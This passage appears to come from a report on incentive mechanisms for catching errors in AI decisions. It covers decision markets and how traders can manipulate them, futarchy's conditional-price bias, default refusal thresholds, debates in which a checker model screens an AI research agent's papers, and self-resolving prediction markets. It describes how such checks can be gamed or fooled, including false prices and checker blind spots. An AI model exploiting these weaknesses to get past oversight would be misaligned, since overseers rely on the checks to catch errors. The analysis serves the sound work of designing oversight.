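Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems will probably not work in low-stakes settings. They hope that carefully confined early systems could do safety research that helps with later ones. They also suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes any, though they think this would solve only part of the problem.

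### Markets that cancel bets on rejected options

Judging an action in advance means predicting what it would do. A decision market pays people for such predictions. The operator opens one prediction market for each option, picks an option using the prices, and cancels the bets on the others, because nobody will see how those would have turned out.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), give the example of a manager choosing between two software developers. The market puts A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%. A trader knows that A's chance is really 70%. In an ordinary prediction market, under the logarithmic payment rule with a constant of $100, correcting A's price would earn

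100 × [0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4)] = $2.16

on average. But the manager will still hire B and cancel the bets on A, so the trader earns nothing for the correction.

The trader can collect the $2.16 by also pushing B's price down to 65%. The manager then hires A, who is ten percentage points less likely than B to finish on time, and cancels the bets on B, so the trader loses no money on the false price. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the same point about cancelled markets in general.

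If A is the better choice, the correction may earn money, but only if it is large enough to change the decision. Suppose A's true chance is 90%. Raising the price from 60% to 90% would get A hired and earn about $23 on average, but the trader would lose $139 if A finished late. A trader who can afford to lose only $50 can raise the price to about 76%, which is still below B's price. The correction then earns nothing unless other traders raise A's price further.

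The problem is worse when the correction would prevent the action. Suppose an AI company will cancel a release if the market price implies more than a 10% chance of a serious incident. The price is 2%, and a trader has evidence that the true chance is 40%. If the trader moves the price to 40%, the company cancels the release and the bets, and the trader earns nothing for preventing the harm. If the trader moves it only to 9%, the release goes ahead and the trader earns about $56 on average. A bounty avoids this problem because the company can pay for the evidence whether or not it releases the model.

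### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give traders a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Their remedy is to choose at random occasionally, and to divide each payment by the probability of the option that was chosen. If the manager hires A 5% of the time, bets on A pay 20 times as much when they count. The trader's average reward for correcting A's price is then

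0.05 × 20 × $2.16 = $2.16,

as if nobody ever cancelled a bet. Pushing B's price down to 65% would now cost about $5.40 on average. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) compares the two rules in simulations with learning agents, which can exploit the rule that always picks the best-looking option.

In this example, random hiring lowers the chance of finishing on time by only half a percentage point. The larger effect is financial. If the market opens at 50%, the operator can lose at most $69 on an option that is certain to be chosen, but $1,386 on one with a 5% chance and $6,931 on one with a 1% chance. The trader's possible loss also grows as that chance falls. A trader who moves A's price from 60% to 70% could lose $575, and would have to deposit that much in advance to earn $2.16 on average. At 4% interest, tying up $575 for a year costs $23.

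Traders could avoid most of that cost by buying claims that pay only if the random draw picks A. Claims worth $575 in that event would cost about $29, and tying up $29 for a year costs a little over $1.

Chen and colleagues admit that managers are unlikely to keep a promise to hire the worse developer now and then. A company that promised to release 5% of the models its traders considered dangerous would have a more serious problem. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests instead rejecting at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. Withholding a safe model is much less risky than releasing a dangerous one. However, this rule improves only the estimates of what happens without the change, and a trader whose warning stops a release still earns nothing.

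*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes an alternative in which a single expert recommends an action. For instance, an expert who would get a bonus if the chosen developer finished on time would have a reason to recommend the better developer. But the manager would lose the benefit of combining what many people know.

### Do conditional prices answer the right question?

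Critics argue that these markets can mislead decision-makers even if nobody manipulates them. Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that prices under futarchy, or governing by decision market, show what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. For example, if Tesla's board fired Elon Musk, traders might conclude that the board's chair was determined to ruin him and would harm the company in other ways. The price conditional on firing him could then be low even if firing him would help the company. Similarly, traders might predict more incidents after a delayed AI release because a delay suggests that the company has found a problem.

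Dynomight also gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The operator will flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 for heads. If traders might learn which side B always lands on before the decision, they will pay more for B, because they get their money back if it turns out to be tails.

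Suppose the decision and the news about B are equally likely to come first. A fair price U for B then satisfies

U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U),

which gives U = 0.74. The market therefore prefers B when the decision comes first, although A is slightly better. The mistake costs only one percentage point here, but the same calculation would favour B over A even if B's chance of heads were only 43%. The possibility of a correction before the decision has made the price worse for a decision that comes before the correction.

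Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, agrees in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that such prices are wrong but thinks operators can avoid the problem. He says the bias arises only when new information can arrive after traders set the price and before the decision. In a version of the coin example with real bets, traders overpriced B at first, but the prices were right by the close, after everyone had learned the truth about B. Hanson recommends letting people with inside information trade, announcing the decision just before it happens, and treating "wait" as a separate option whenever the timing is uncertain.

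*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* adds that the coin example depends on artificial conditions, such as knowing the exact odds. But AI assessments often produce new information at unpredictable times. Hanson's solution would then need a new market at each possible decision date, and each might attract few traders.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* raises a further objection to schemes in which a project adopts whatever proposals markets expect to raise the value of its digital tokens. People who submit proposals can sometimes raise the relevant price without creating any value, so these schemes again have to rely on fallible human reviewers to screen the proposals.

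### Waiting, or keeping a way back

A decision-maker can also reduce the number of uncorrected errors by waiting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plan contains an error that would do $1 million of harm, and each hour of delay costs $500. With corrections at the constant rate above, the average cost of waiting t hours is

500t + 100,000e^(−t/48).

This is lowest at t = 48 × ln[100,000/(48 × 500)], or about 69 hours.

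| Delay | Cost of the delay | Average harm from uncorrected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 24 hours | $12,000 | $61,000 | $73,000 |
| 69 hours | $34,500 | $24,000 | $58,000 |
| 144 hours | $72,000 | $5,000 | $77,000 |

If the error would do only $200,000 of harm, the company should not wait. The calculation also assumes that a later deadline does not slow correctors down, but some may use the extra time to wait for one another.

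Making the decision reversible can be cheaper than delaying it. Suppose the same error does $1,000 of harm an hour until someone corrects it and the company can then undo the decision. Acting at once costs an average of 10% × 48 hours × $1,000 an hour, or $4,800. Waiting an hour would cost $500 and save only about $100. A company can come close to this by giving a new model to a few users first and keeping the ability to withdraw it. It cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or undo what they did with it.

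### What to do with an unresolved challenge

If time runs out while a challenge is still unresolved, the decision-maker needs a default. Let A be the loss from accepting a bad action, F the loss from refusing a good one, and b the chance that the challenged action is bad. Refusing is better when bA > (1 − b)F, which means

b > F/(A + F).

| Loss from accepting a bad action | Loss from refusing a good one | Refuse if the chance that it is bad exceeds |
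|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |

Refusal is usually the safer default for irreversible actions, because the company can still accept a good action later and loses only time. But sometimes refusing causes lasting damage, as when a company delays an urgent security repair.

The default also affects who objects. Suppose 5% of proposed actions are bad, and correctors challenge 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. About 30% of challenged actions are then bad, so refusing them all makes sense if accepting a bad action does at least 2.4 times as much harm as refusing a good one. But automatic refusal lets anyone block a rival's project by objecting. If baseless objections rise until half of the good actions are challenged, only 8% of challenged actions are bad, and automatic refusal makes sense only if accepting a bad action does about 12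 times as much harm as refusing a good one.

By contrast, accepting any claim that nobody has disproved rewards a claimant for making errors hard to find and for prolonging the dispute until the deadline. Prover-estimator debate removes this incentive by rejecting unstable arguments, but honest claimants then lose when they have no stable argument to offer.

Buhl and colleagues also choose refusal for the research agent's finished paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Suppose a sound paper passes each debate 95% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If the results are independent, three debates let through 86% of sound papers and 0.8% of false ones. Ten debates would stop almost every false paper but also reject 40% of the sound ones. But if a false paper passes because the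 checker has a blind spot, it may pass every time, so more debates would reject more sound papers without catching the false one.

### Paying before anyone knows the truth

Faster payment can encourage correctors to start work sooner, even when the truth will take years to emerge. In the report's original example, a successful correction earns 100, a failed one loses 50, and the work costs 20. Suppose a corrector who waits for the true outcome has a 90% chance of winning, but the reward loses half its value during the wait. The average gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 − 20 = 20. An immediate payment with only a 60% chance of success has the same average gain, 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 − 20 = 20.

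Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs the true answer. Traders give their forecasts one at a time, and the market closes with a fixed probability after each one. If that probability is 10%, the market collects ten forecasts on average. The last forecast stands in for the true answer, because the final trader has seen all the earlier ones. Earlier traders earn money if they moved the price towards that last forecast. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final trader.

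With a payment constant of 100, a trader who raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 earns about 17 if the last forecast is 0.8, and loses about 9 if it is 0.5. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a trader's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof requires enough informed, fully rational traders who share starting beliefs and whose information is independent of each other's once the true answer is fixed. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that honesty cannot be guaranteed without shared starting beliefs.

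Copies of one AI model may share starting beliefs, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a market gives a plan a 90% chance of being safe, and a trader who has found a dangerous flaw lowers this to 30%. If later traders don't understand the warning and return the price to 90%, and the market settles at that price, the trader loses about 79 points. If the market settled on the true answer instead, the trader would gain about 195. Paying traders early, based on a later price, therefore helps those who correct errors only if later traders can recognise a good correction.

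People may also learn to agree with one another instead of telling the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment on a related method, which pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's. Participants paid this way were less truthful than those who received a fixed payment, because they learned to coordinate their answers. In the experiment, coordinating was easy and honesty took no effort, so a fixed payment might do worse when finding the truth takes work.

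Hossain and colleagues instead settle such questions using the evidence that traders submit. Once there is enough evidence, the market draws an answer at random, favouring the one with more support. If 100 pieces of evidence split 60–40 between two answers, the leading answer might have an 88% chance of winning. A 61–39 split would raise this to 90%. Because each piece makes so little difference, a trader gains little by hiding unfavourable evidence.

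This rule works best when each piece of evidence is one of many similar tests, such as the questions used to compare two language models. It would work badly if 99 routine tests suggested that a plan was safe and a single test revealed a fatal flaw. Hossain and colleagues also assume that traders already have their evidence, so their proof does not show that anyone would pay to look for that flaw.
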